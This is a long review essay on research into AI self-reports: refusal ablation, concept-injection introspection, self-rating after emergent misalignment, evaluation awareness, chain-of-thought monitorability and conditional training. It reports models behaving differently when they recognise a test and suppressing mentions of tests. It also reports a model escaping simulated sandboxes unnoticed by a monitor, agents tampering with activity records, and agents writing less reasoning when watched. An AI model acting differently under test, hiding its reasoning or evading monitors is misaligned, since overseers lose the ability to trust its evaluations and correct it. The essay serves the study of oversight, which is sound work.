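Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In one test, the model reads a short story about an office and answers questions such as whether Arthur wanted to help his shy colleague Marta. The chat models answered 78.6% correctly, and their accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower after ablation. In another test, the model has to say where some grapes are after several people have moved them and told each other about it, not always truthfully. Accuracy was 40.5%, and it was 0.2 points higher after ablation. Neither change was significant, though the office test had only 70 questions, so a difference of a few points could have gone undetected.

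The March version included a third test, which also showed no significant change. In that version, ablation lowered the score on the grapes test by 4.2 points (p = 0.063), so if anything the models did slightly better with their refusals intact.

Equal theory of mind scores before and after ablation suggest that safety training did not suppress the ability through the refusal direction, because removing that direction should then have raised the scores. But the scores would also be equal if the training had damaged the weights that theory of mind depends on, since ablation would not repair them. Ruling that out would require comparing versions of a model with and without the training.

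Kim and colleagues remark that the models available when they began the study did get worse at theory of mind when their claims to be conscious were suppressed. They say this changed with each new release, and they call the improvement an engineering accomplishment. They give no scores for the earlier models, so the size of the loss is unknown. Still, the remark suggests that developers can't assume that suppressing these claims will leave theory of mind intact, since that may depend on how carefully they train.

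### How good a substitute is ablation?

Kim and colleagues use the ablated model to simulate a model without safety training. If the simulation were accurate, we might expect its ratings to resemble those of the people whose writing it learned from. Ablation does move the ratings for animals toward human ratings. But the ablated models rate chatbots at 4.39, against a human average of 2.57, and they exceed the human average for technology by almost as much. This suggests that ablation may do more than undo the training, though a model without safety training might well rate chatbots higher than a survey panel does, because training text includes plenty of science fiction about thinking machines.

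Kim and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 260 harmful requests, such as for help with tax fraud, and 260 harmless ones. These requests had almost nothing to do with minds. About 89% of the harmful ones concerned malicious use, and none concerned relationships between people and AI. Perhaps models learn to deny having a mind through the same mechanism they use to refuse help with crimes. But deleting a direction that makes a model refuse could also make it more agreeable in general, and an agreeable model might rate almost anything higher. Asking the ablated models to rate ordinary physical properties, such as how durable a robot is, would help distinguish these explanations.

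Kim and colleagues did use such questions in a different test, which compared Llama-3-8B's internal states before and after its developers turned it into a chat model. They measured the angle between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for attributing minds to things. An angle of 90° means the two directions are unrelated, and a larger angle means they are partly opposed. Averaged over the layers, the angle widened from 100° to 110°. It did not change significantly when the questions were about physical properties, and the angle between refusal and theory of mind stayed at 86°.

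This evidence doesn't rely on ablation, and it fits the claim that training links talk of minds to harmful compliance. The change is modest, though, and it reflects everything the developers did to turn the base model into an assistant, not just safety training. The base model's ratings of animals and chatbots would be a more direct comparison.

In the July version, Kim and colleagues also pushed the models along a "consciousness" direction, the difference between their average internal states when affirming and denying consciousness. Self-ratings rose to 7.04 and ratings of animals to 7.54. Ratings of everything else rose too, and the gap between animals and technology shrank to 0.7 points. Kim and colleagues chose a strength that moved self-ratings by 2 to 7 points, so the size of that effect partly reflects their choice. The models' answers to 95 questions from a large American social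 survey, including whether there is life after death, moved closer to the public's. But accuracy on the grapes test fell significantly, by 6.8 points, so making a model assert its consciousness may impair social reasoning even where ablating refusal does not.

The models' ratings of themselves never differed significantly from their ratings of chatbots. Kim and colleagues see this as a possible sign of self-referential processing, because ablation and steering raised the ratings of chatbots and technology furthest above human levels. More simply, the model may answer questions about itself from a general opinion of chatbots, which it could have learned entirely from text. Its self-reports would then contain no information about that particular model.

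### Noticing an injected concept

Concept injection gives a question about internal states a known answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, and Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used it on open models to find out where the answers come from. To represent bread, they recorded the model's internal state at one layer after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 unrelated words. During the test they added the result, v, to the residual stream at that layer:

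h' = h + αv

Here h is the original state and α sets the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural activity and would do so in half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Another language model judged whether each answer reported an injected thought and whether it named the right concept.

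Detecting the injection is more informative than naming the injected concept. A model whose internal states have been pushed toward bread is likely to write "bread" for that reason alone, but nothing about bread makes "yes" a more likely answer to a question about injected thoughts.

Most of the experiments used Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. At an injection strength of 2, the chat model reported 10.8% of the injections, with no false alarms. After Macar and colleagues ablated its refusal direction, it reported 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose to 7.3%. They suggest that learning to refuse also teaches a model to deny having thoughts, which keeps it from reporting injections it detects.

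Detection also depended on the concept. At an injection strength of 4, the chat model always reported garlic but never silk or irony. In one irony trial, it denied any injected thought but then wrote that it felt "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke", so the injection had plainly affected its output.

### Separating sensitivity from criterion

Ablation raised both hits and false alarms, as a lower criterion would. To see whether sensitivity also rose, we need d' for both versions. Calculating it for the chat model requires an assumption, because its false-alarm rate of 0% would make d' infinite. A common correction counts half a false alarm instead of none, which gives a rate of 0.5% for 100 trials without an injection and 0.1% for 500.

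| Gemma3-27B | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40–42% | 42.3% | about 0 | 0.2 |
| Chat model, assuming 0.5% false alarms | 10.8% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Chat model, assuming 0.1% false alarms | 10.8% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Chat model with refusal ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion fell substantially under either assumption, but the change in sensitivity depends on which one is right. If the chat model's false-alarm rate was 0.5%, lowering its threshold until that rate reached 7.3% would raise its hit rate to about 45%. That would account for roughly two thirds of the gain, and improved sensitivity would explain the rest. If the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, lowering the threshold would account for the whole gain.

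The calculation also assumes that evidence for an injection varies equally in trials with and without one. Since detection ranged from 0% to 100% across concepts, the evidence probably varies more in trials with an injection. If so, the formula overstates the sensitivity of a very cautious detector, and ablation may have improved sensitivity more than these figures suggest. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in both versions, trial by trial, would give a better estimate.

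Macar and colleagues measure detection as hits minus false alarms. Like accuracy, this score can rise when only the threshold for saying yes has moved. They found that ablation raised the score in four other models too, while deleting random directions of the same size usually did not. The effect is therefore specific to refusal, but the score can't show whether refusal had been lowering the models' sensitivity or only raising their threshold.

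When the chat model reported an injection, it named the right concept 43% of the time, compared with 38% for the ablated model. The additional reports were therefore almost as likely to name the right concept as the original ones. This only weakly supports better detection, because an injected concept can affect what a model writes after "yes" even when the "yes" was a guess.

### What preference training adds

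Gemma's base model, which had no refusal training, was the worst at reporting injections. One might expect it to be the best if refusal makes a model hide what it detects. It reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one, so its reports contained no information. Changing its threshold for reporting could not produce the chat model's performance, so training after the base stage must have added sensitivity, at least as measured by the model's answers.

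Macar and colleagues identified when the change happened during the training of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy from every training stage. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the model reported an injection 11.5 points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After DPO, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one, with almost no false alarms.

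To find out which part of DPO mattered, the researchers started from the copy of the model that had been fine-tuned on good answers and trained it further in several ways.

| Further training | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the labels "preferred" and "rejected" shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO without any safety examples | +11.5 |
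| DPO on safety examples only | +3.8 |

Training apparently has to teach a model to prefer better answers over worse ones to affect its reports about internal states. The subject of the training examples matters much less, and safety examples are neither necessary nor especially helpful. Macar and colleagues did not find out why this kind of training has that effect.

Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. An injection activates a very large number of features in the layers just after it, each of which contributes a little evidence. Together these weaken a much smaller group of features in later layers, called gates. The gates push the model toward answering "no" and are most active when there has been no injection. Resetting 200 of them to the values they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The most important gate hardly shows this pattern of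 activity in the base model. It still shows the pattern after the refusal direction is ablated, so the default "no" and the refusal direction seem to be largely separate obstacles to reporting an injection.

These results also bear on Kim and colleagues' use of ablation, because they show that deleting the refusal direction doesn't return a model to its state before post-training. The ablated Gemma has a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, compared with 42.3% for the base model. Ablation leaves intact nearly everything else the model learned in post-training, including the circuit that makes its reports accurate.

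### Training a model to deny or report internal states

Macar and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the kind of training that Kim and colleagues worry about. They applied DPO to five finished chat models, using about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having thoughts and internal states and the rejected answer denied it. This improved detection in four of the five models at a strength of 2, and false alarms stayed near zero. Pairs in which the preferred answer claimed only a functional counterpart of human feelings improved detection in all five. Training the models to write more emotionally, however, raised false alarms sharply.

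A habit of denying inner states can suppress a model's accurate reports about an event inside it, but a model that claims to have inner states isn't necessarily right. Training a model to say that it has emotions might make it report an injected vector more accurately and describe its feelings less accurately. Researchers can check only the reports about the vector, because they know what they injected.

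The model also seems able to detect many more injections than it usually reports. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to make Gemma report 400 injected concepts correctly, and added it to the model's internal states in every trial. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, still with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same in every trial, it contains no information about whether a concept was injected. That information must come from the rest of the network, whose weights did not change. With a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, the model with the added vector has a d' of at least 3.2, although the injections were stronger than in the ablation experiment.

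### Signals that fade before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between internal states and answers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept into the model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could still draw on the internal states from that part, which transformers store for later use.

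When asked directly whether it detected an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. If we treat these as rates of false alarms and hits, d' rises from about 0.1 to 2.2 with the same weights. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the model could not detect injections.

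To see what happened before the model answered, they used the logit lens, which converts the internal states at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell steeply in the last two or three layers. They offer several explanations for this but don't test them. Post-training may discourage claims of self-awareness, models may have learned from ordinary text that AI systems don't make such claims, or models may answer "no" out of caution when a question is unfamiliar. Macar and colleagues' gates could plausibly be the mechanism, but nobody has shown that the same features operate in Qwen.

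Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes to anything. They asked unrelated questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the injection changed these answers by less than 0.2 points. But it changed the answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injections. The effect is therefore not a uniform bias toward "yes", but part of it may be a general disturbance that changes answers whenever the model is unsure.

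Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. Under the best prompt, its internal states near the output identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise couldn't produce this pattern. Critics reply that it may show only that the concept is still active, not that the model recognized it had been injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree.

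Prompts that help one model can hurt another. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen also did well without the document when the question was vaguer and asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. A developer who wants to know whether training has damaged a model's self-reports therefore needs to try several wordings before and after training, and to examine the model's internal states. Otherwise, they could mistake a changed response to one wording for a loss of the ability.

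### Reporting a tendency after training reverses it

An injected concept is an artificial event that lasts a few seconds, but the forum company would be more interested in lasting tendencies, such as rudeness. Research on whether models can report these goes back to *Tell me about yourself* (2025), which fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it. A model trained to write insecure code could afterwards state that its code was insecure, an ability that Betley and colleagues called behavioral self-awareness.

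The forum company's model has had a tendency trained out, so its self-report has to change in the opposite direction. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested both directions on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They first fine-tuned each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. This narrow training can make a model harmful on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When asked for an opinion on immigration, one of the trivia models recommended closing the borders completely. The researchers then realigned the models by fine-tuning them on the same questions with correct answers or secure code.

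To measure behavior, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and GPT-4.1 rated the replies. To measure self-reports, they asked each model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful. The model chose one of the two words, gave a number from 0 to 10, rated statements about itself, or answered under a rule such as that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, where its choice of language counted as its self-report. All scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

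| Trivia models | Harmfulness, before → after realignment | Self-rated harmfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Average | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.14 |

Before any of this training, the models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and 0.02 for self-rated harmfulness. On average, realignment reversed about 44% of the rise in harmfulness but 80% of the rise in self-rated harmfulness, so self-reports alone would have made it look far more successful than it was. The gap comes mainly from the two smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini behaved almost as harmfully after realignment as before it, yet its self-rated harmfulness fell by more than half.

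The code models' self-ratings fell along with their harmfulness on average, but the individual models don't follow this pattern. Average harmfulness fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and the average self-rating from 0.36 to 0.23. For GPT-4.1 mini, however, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32 while the self-rating rose from 0.24 to 0.31. Across all 15 versions, harmfulness and the self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. That is strong enough to distinguish badly misaligned models from the originals, but not to make the self-rating a good measure of how well a particular repair has worked.

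### Why the comparison is uneven

Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten replies to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one, whereas the self-ratings are averages over hundreds of answers. Suppose that each reply is either harmful or harmless, with the same chance p of being harmful. The chance that the worst of ten is harmful is then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If training lowers the chance of a harmful reply from 20% to 5%, the worst-of-ten rate (the chance that at least one of ten replies is harmful) falls only from 89% to 40%. A model that rated itself on its typical behavior would therefore correctly report a bigger improvement than the harmfulness score shows.

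This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If we treat the trivia models' average scores as worst-of-ten rates and work backward, p falls from 11.6% to 5.5%, compared with 0.7% for the original models. Realignment would then have reversed about 57% of the rise in harmful replies, well short of 80%. The calculation is crude because some prompts draw harmful replies more often than others, and many replies are only partly harmful. Scoring all ten replies would give a much better comparison. But for a company worried about rare, serious failures, the worst reply may be the more relevant measure, and a self-report of typical behavior would miss those failures.

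Confusion can raise a low self-rating. A model that chooses at random between "harmless" and "harmful" scores 0.5 on average, and Vaugrante and colleagues also gave 0.5 to ambiguous answers to that question and to the one about languages. The code models often produced random or irrelevant output, so confusion could partly explain their rise from near zero to 0.36. The trivia models' score of 0.62 is harder to explain this way.

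The trivia models' self-reports may have a different explanation. These models were trained to answer short questions wrongly, so a model that would normally describe itself as harmless could say "harmful" just because it is the wrong answer, without having any information about its own conduct. Training on correct answers would then bring "harmless" back, even in a model that still writes harmful replies. This would explain why the self-reports recovered so much better than the behavior. It also fits the finding that the trivia models' self-reports looked most harmful when they chose between two words, which resembles a quiz question, and least harmful when they gave a number.

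Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining themselves. They recommend self-reports only as a complement to tests of behavior, partly because a model capable of deception might misreport its tendencies. Someone could check whether the trivia models were simply answering wrongly by asking them neutral questions about themselves, such as whether they are language models or which company made them. If the misaligned models got these wrong too, and the realigned ones got them right, both groups' ratings of their own harmfulness would be weak evidence of whether they knew how they behaved.

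## Evaluation awareness: when a model stops saying what it notices

Models sometimes say, without being asked, that a conversation looks like a test, and developers watch for these remarks. They often appear in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Evaluation awareness is the recognition that these remarks express. If training makes the remarks rarer, the model may still recognize tests as well as before.

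### Why developers count mentions of testing

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would with real users. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that a model that recognizes the test may change its behavior to look less dangerous. Developers therefore have another language model read the tested model's reasoning and count how often that reasoning mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the count was so high.

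How much recognizing an evaluation matters varies from model to model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added a line to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

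In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. Counting how often models mention tests doesn't capture this effect, because it leaves out what the model thinks the test is for.

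Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, which is verbalized if it appears in the model's text and unverbalized if it doesn't. If a newer model mentions being tested less often than its predecessor did, it may recognize tests less often, which would make its test results easier to trust. Or it may recognize them as often as before but no longer write that down, in which case the developer has lost a warning and the results are no easier to trust.

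### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, compared two Claude models in both ways. The results appear in the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, that Anthropic (2026) published for Claude Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote these figures from it:

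| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5, but when asked, it identified tests almost four times as often. Counting only the spontaneous mentions would therefore misleadingly suggest that Opus 4.6 noticed tests less often.

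The quoted figures don't include a false-alarm rate, so part of the rise from 12.5% to 45.5% could come from a greater tendency to call any conversation a test. Even then, the model with the higher rate would be more likely to say "test" when asked and less likely to bring it up unprompted. Being asked may also lead a model to recognize a test that it hadn't recognized while working. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that any particular part of training made unprompted mentions rarer.

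METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

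The decline in mentions has not been steady. UK AISI published newer findings in December 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A 96% rate is hard to use, as a 2.3% rate is, but for the opposite reason. If a model raises the possibility in almost every run, the remark no longer shows which runs it took for tests.

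*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use separately from its propensity to do so. Opus 4.6 is an example of a model for which a single number wouldn't adequately describe both.

### Training a model to stop mentioning tests

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning and gave it another way to signal that it had recognized one. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether such training also stops a model from recognizing tests.

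The first step was to teach Qwen the signal. GPT-4.1 wrote roughly 164,000 documents about an invented company whose "X100" models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training on these documents, Qwen did the same, most reliably when an instruction at the start told it that it was an X100 model. But it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to add the symbol.

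To remove that reasoning, Donnelly and colleagues collected the model's answers to benchmark questions and to messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They kept the benchmark answers that included the symbol and the WildChat answers that didn't. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cut every remark about tests or the symbol from the reasoning and changed as little else as possible. The researchers then used fine-tuning and DPO to make the edited versions more likely than the originals. They also made a second copy of each pair of edited and original answers, in which the rejected answer left out the symbol on benchmark questions or included it on WildChat messages. This was meant to keep the model using the symbol correctly while training removed the remarks from its reasoning.

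The table gives results for the trained model with the X100 instruction. A judge model counted remarks that a prompt looks like a test question and remarks that someone intends to evaluate the model. Each arrow goes from the original Qwen's result to the trained model's.

| | Mentions a test question | Mentions an intent to evaluate | Symbol appears | Symbol appears when told it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
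| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34.5% → 17.0% | 0% → 0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% → 20.0% | 2.5% → 0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% → 0% | 14.0% → 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 1.5% → 0% | 7.5% → 0% | 2.6% | 93.9% |
| WildChat (real users) | 7.5% → 1.5% | 9.5% → 1.0% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

On MMLU, mentions of a test question fell by half, but the symbol appeared on nearly every answer, and on 90.8% even without the X100 instruction. So on most of these questions, the model signaled a test without mentioning one in its reasoning. It seems to have still recognized the tests but suppressed the mention.

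The symbol might, however, be a habit that the model attaches to multiple-choice questions without judging whether they are part of an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues found some evidence against this. When the instruction added that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in only 0.1% of MMLU answers, although the questions had not changed. The symbol is therefore tied to the idea of evaluation. But a model that has learned the rule "add § in evaluations" could obey such a statement directly, regardless of how it would otherwise have judged the question. Telling the model that it was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, lowered the rate only to 98.3%.

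HarmBench gave a different result. The original model sometimes remarked that someone might be evaluating it. After training, those remarks almost disappeared. The symbol was also rare, appearing on 5.0% of answers with the X100 instruction and on none without it. The model could still produce the symbol on these requests, and did so 94.3% of the time when told it was in a test. But there is no evidence that it recognized the test from the request alone.

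The training may have damaged that recognition, or the model may still recognize the test but never have learned to attach the symbol to this kind of recognition. Across all the datasets, the symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen had mentioned a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not where it had mentioned an intent to evaluate (−0.09). Donnelly and colleagues dropped benchmark answers that lacked the symbol, which may have contributed, since the second stage of training then probably contained few cases where the only clue was a suspicious request. Comparing the symbol's rate on HarmBench before and after that stage would show whether the loss happened there.

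The symbol was also rare in tests where the model acted as an agent and used tools, even when the model was told in the instruction that it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the format of these tests, which was very different from the training examples. Their result is therefore weakest for agents, the case where developers worry most that a model will recognize a test without saying so.

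### Reading the recognition from inside

If a model no longer mentions tests, a developer might look for the recognition in its internal states. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of tool, all built on the original Qwen without any information about the symbol. They used linear probes; the Jacobian Lens, which translates an internal state into the words it makes more likely; and Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an internal state. Each tool had to predict whether an answer would contain the symbol, based on internal states from before the symbol appeared.

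Over four datasets, the best of ten probes reached a median AUC of 0.661, the best of 22 lens readings 0.717 and the best of 18 oracle readings 0.632, where guessing gives 0.5. Picking the best of each makes the tools look more accurate than they are. Results on one dataset, BBH, also mean little, because the first word of its prompts predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. On another, Triggers, none of these three did clearly better than chance.

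A poor score here is also ambiguous. The tools may be too weak to detect the recognition, or the symbol may depend on superficial features of a question that have little to do with what the tools measure. Either way, a developer could not have relied on the tools to replace the missing remarks.

Anthropic already uses internal readings to estimate evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much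 the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The work of Donnelly and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the readings themselves, although the investigator reviews a whole transcript, which may reveal much more than a single internal state.

### Mentions across OLMo-3's training stages

Ordinary training also changes how often a model mentions tests. Heidari and colleagues measured this in two sizes of OLMo-3, using a copy from each stage of training. They gave each copy 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and collected three answers per prompt. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer showed even a weak sign of awareness of being tested.

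| Answers with any sign of awareness | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning on good answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training for reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Only the 7B model mentioned tests less often after DPO, with the count falling from about 112 to 75 out of 3,000 answers. This drop of a third could more easily be due to chance than the totals suggest, because each prompt produced three answers, which aren't independent. None of this training was meant to stop the model from mentioning tests.

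Heidari and colleagues also computed an evaluation direction at each stage, using 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction changed considerably between the base model and the first fine-tuned copy, but hardly moved after that, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between any two later stages. Over those stages, mentions fell by a third in the small model and later rose by more than half in the large one. The rate of mentions can evidently change substantially while the model's internal direction for distinguishing a user from an evaluator stays nearly the same.

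That doesn't establish how well the model recognizes a particular test. Across six models, a prompt's position along the direction at best weakly predicted whether the answer mentioned a test, with rank correlations below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well. Yet pushing the internal states toward the evaluation side made mentions more common. Donnelly and colleagues found the same pattern with a direction built from the same set of prompt pairs. It predicted the symbol no better than chance on most of their datasets, but pushing the model along it raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. So a direction can influence what a model says about tests without being a reliable sign that the model has noticed one.

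### Telling a model not to mention something

A developer can also keep a model from mentioning something by telling it not to. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested what this does inside Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it harder to avoid thinking of one. The researchers trained linear probes to detect a concept, then compared prompts that forbid mentioning it with similar prompts that don't bring it up. They excluded answers in which the model mentioned the concept anyway.

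The probe could still detect the forbidden concepts in the model's internal states. When those states were averaged over all the words, the probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was up to 0.63 higher under a ban than when the concept was absent, and it stayed high through nearly the whole network. At the last word alone, the difference was at most 0.28, peaking in the third layer and fading in later ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model represents the concept while reading the instruction, then weakens that representation as it prepares a compliant answer.

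The average over all words is bound to be somewhat high, because "do not mention knives" contains the word "knives". To check this, they described the banned concept instead of naming it, and the probe still detected it. But a description also conveys the concept, and a model has to understand what it may not mention in order to avoid it. They also report that the answers drifted toward related ideas, much as someone describing a kitchen without mentioning knives might bring up chopping boards.

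This is weaker evidence than a training experiment would be. Like Mistral's safety instruction, a ban in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't destroy knowledge. It also reminds the model of the concept every time. A model trained not to mention tests gets no such reminder, so it must recognize the test from its content, using weights that the training has changed. The white bear study shows that a model can keep a concept active while avoiding the word. Donnelly and colleagues tried to measure whether a model would still notice the concept unaided after training, with a good result on MMLU and an unclear one on HarmBench.

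### What overseers lose

Companies increasingly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions, its reasoning or both. A monitor that reads reasoning can find only what the model writes there. If a developer trains away remarks about being tested, perhaps because they make test results look unreliable, the monitor loses its easiest sign that a model is treating a situation as a test. Donnelly and colleagues removed most of these remarks using only standard methods, and general abilities declined only slightly.

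The problem extends beyond remarks about tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is models' need to write down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models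 leave things out on their own.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how models become able to reason without writing the reasoning down and to control the reasoning they do write. Better text prediction during pretraining, along with some architecture changes, improves the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

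Monitoring a model's actions can only partly replace reading its reasoning. UK AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

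Written reasoning is still useful. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, their reasoning showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully falsified it. But OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

Developers can rely less on models saying that they are being tested. They can ask models afterwards whether a conversation was a test, and include real conversations to measure how often models mistake those for tests. They can also compare behavior in tests with behavior in matched real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A large gap is a reason to distrust the test, even if the model never said it was being tested.

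## Removing a behavior while keeping the ability to recognize it

The forum company needs a model that understands insults but doesn't write them. Filtering removes some of that understanding, and ordinary safety training isn't designed to protect it. Other methods try to keep the understanding while removing the behavior. They label bad text, rewrite it, confine the bad behavior to a detachable part of the model, or train the model to report its failures separately from its task. Most papers on these methods measured only whether the behavior became rarer.

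### Labeling the bad text

In conditional training, a model learns from bad text that carries a label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an automated classifier to score every sentence of the training text for toxicity. They put a "good" marker in front of each sentence below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the others. They then trained the model on all of it, maximizing

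log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where each x is a sentence and each c is its marker. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker. When someone uses it, the software starts the text with the "good" marker.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It worked better than deleting toxic documents or introducing the markers only late in training. But the toxicity scores came from the same classifier that had assigned the markers, so the models may still have written kinds of abuse that the classifier misses. The models could also still be prompted to write toxic text. Over ten rounds, an automated search kept finding prompts that drew more toxic responses, with no clear sign of leveling off.

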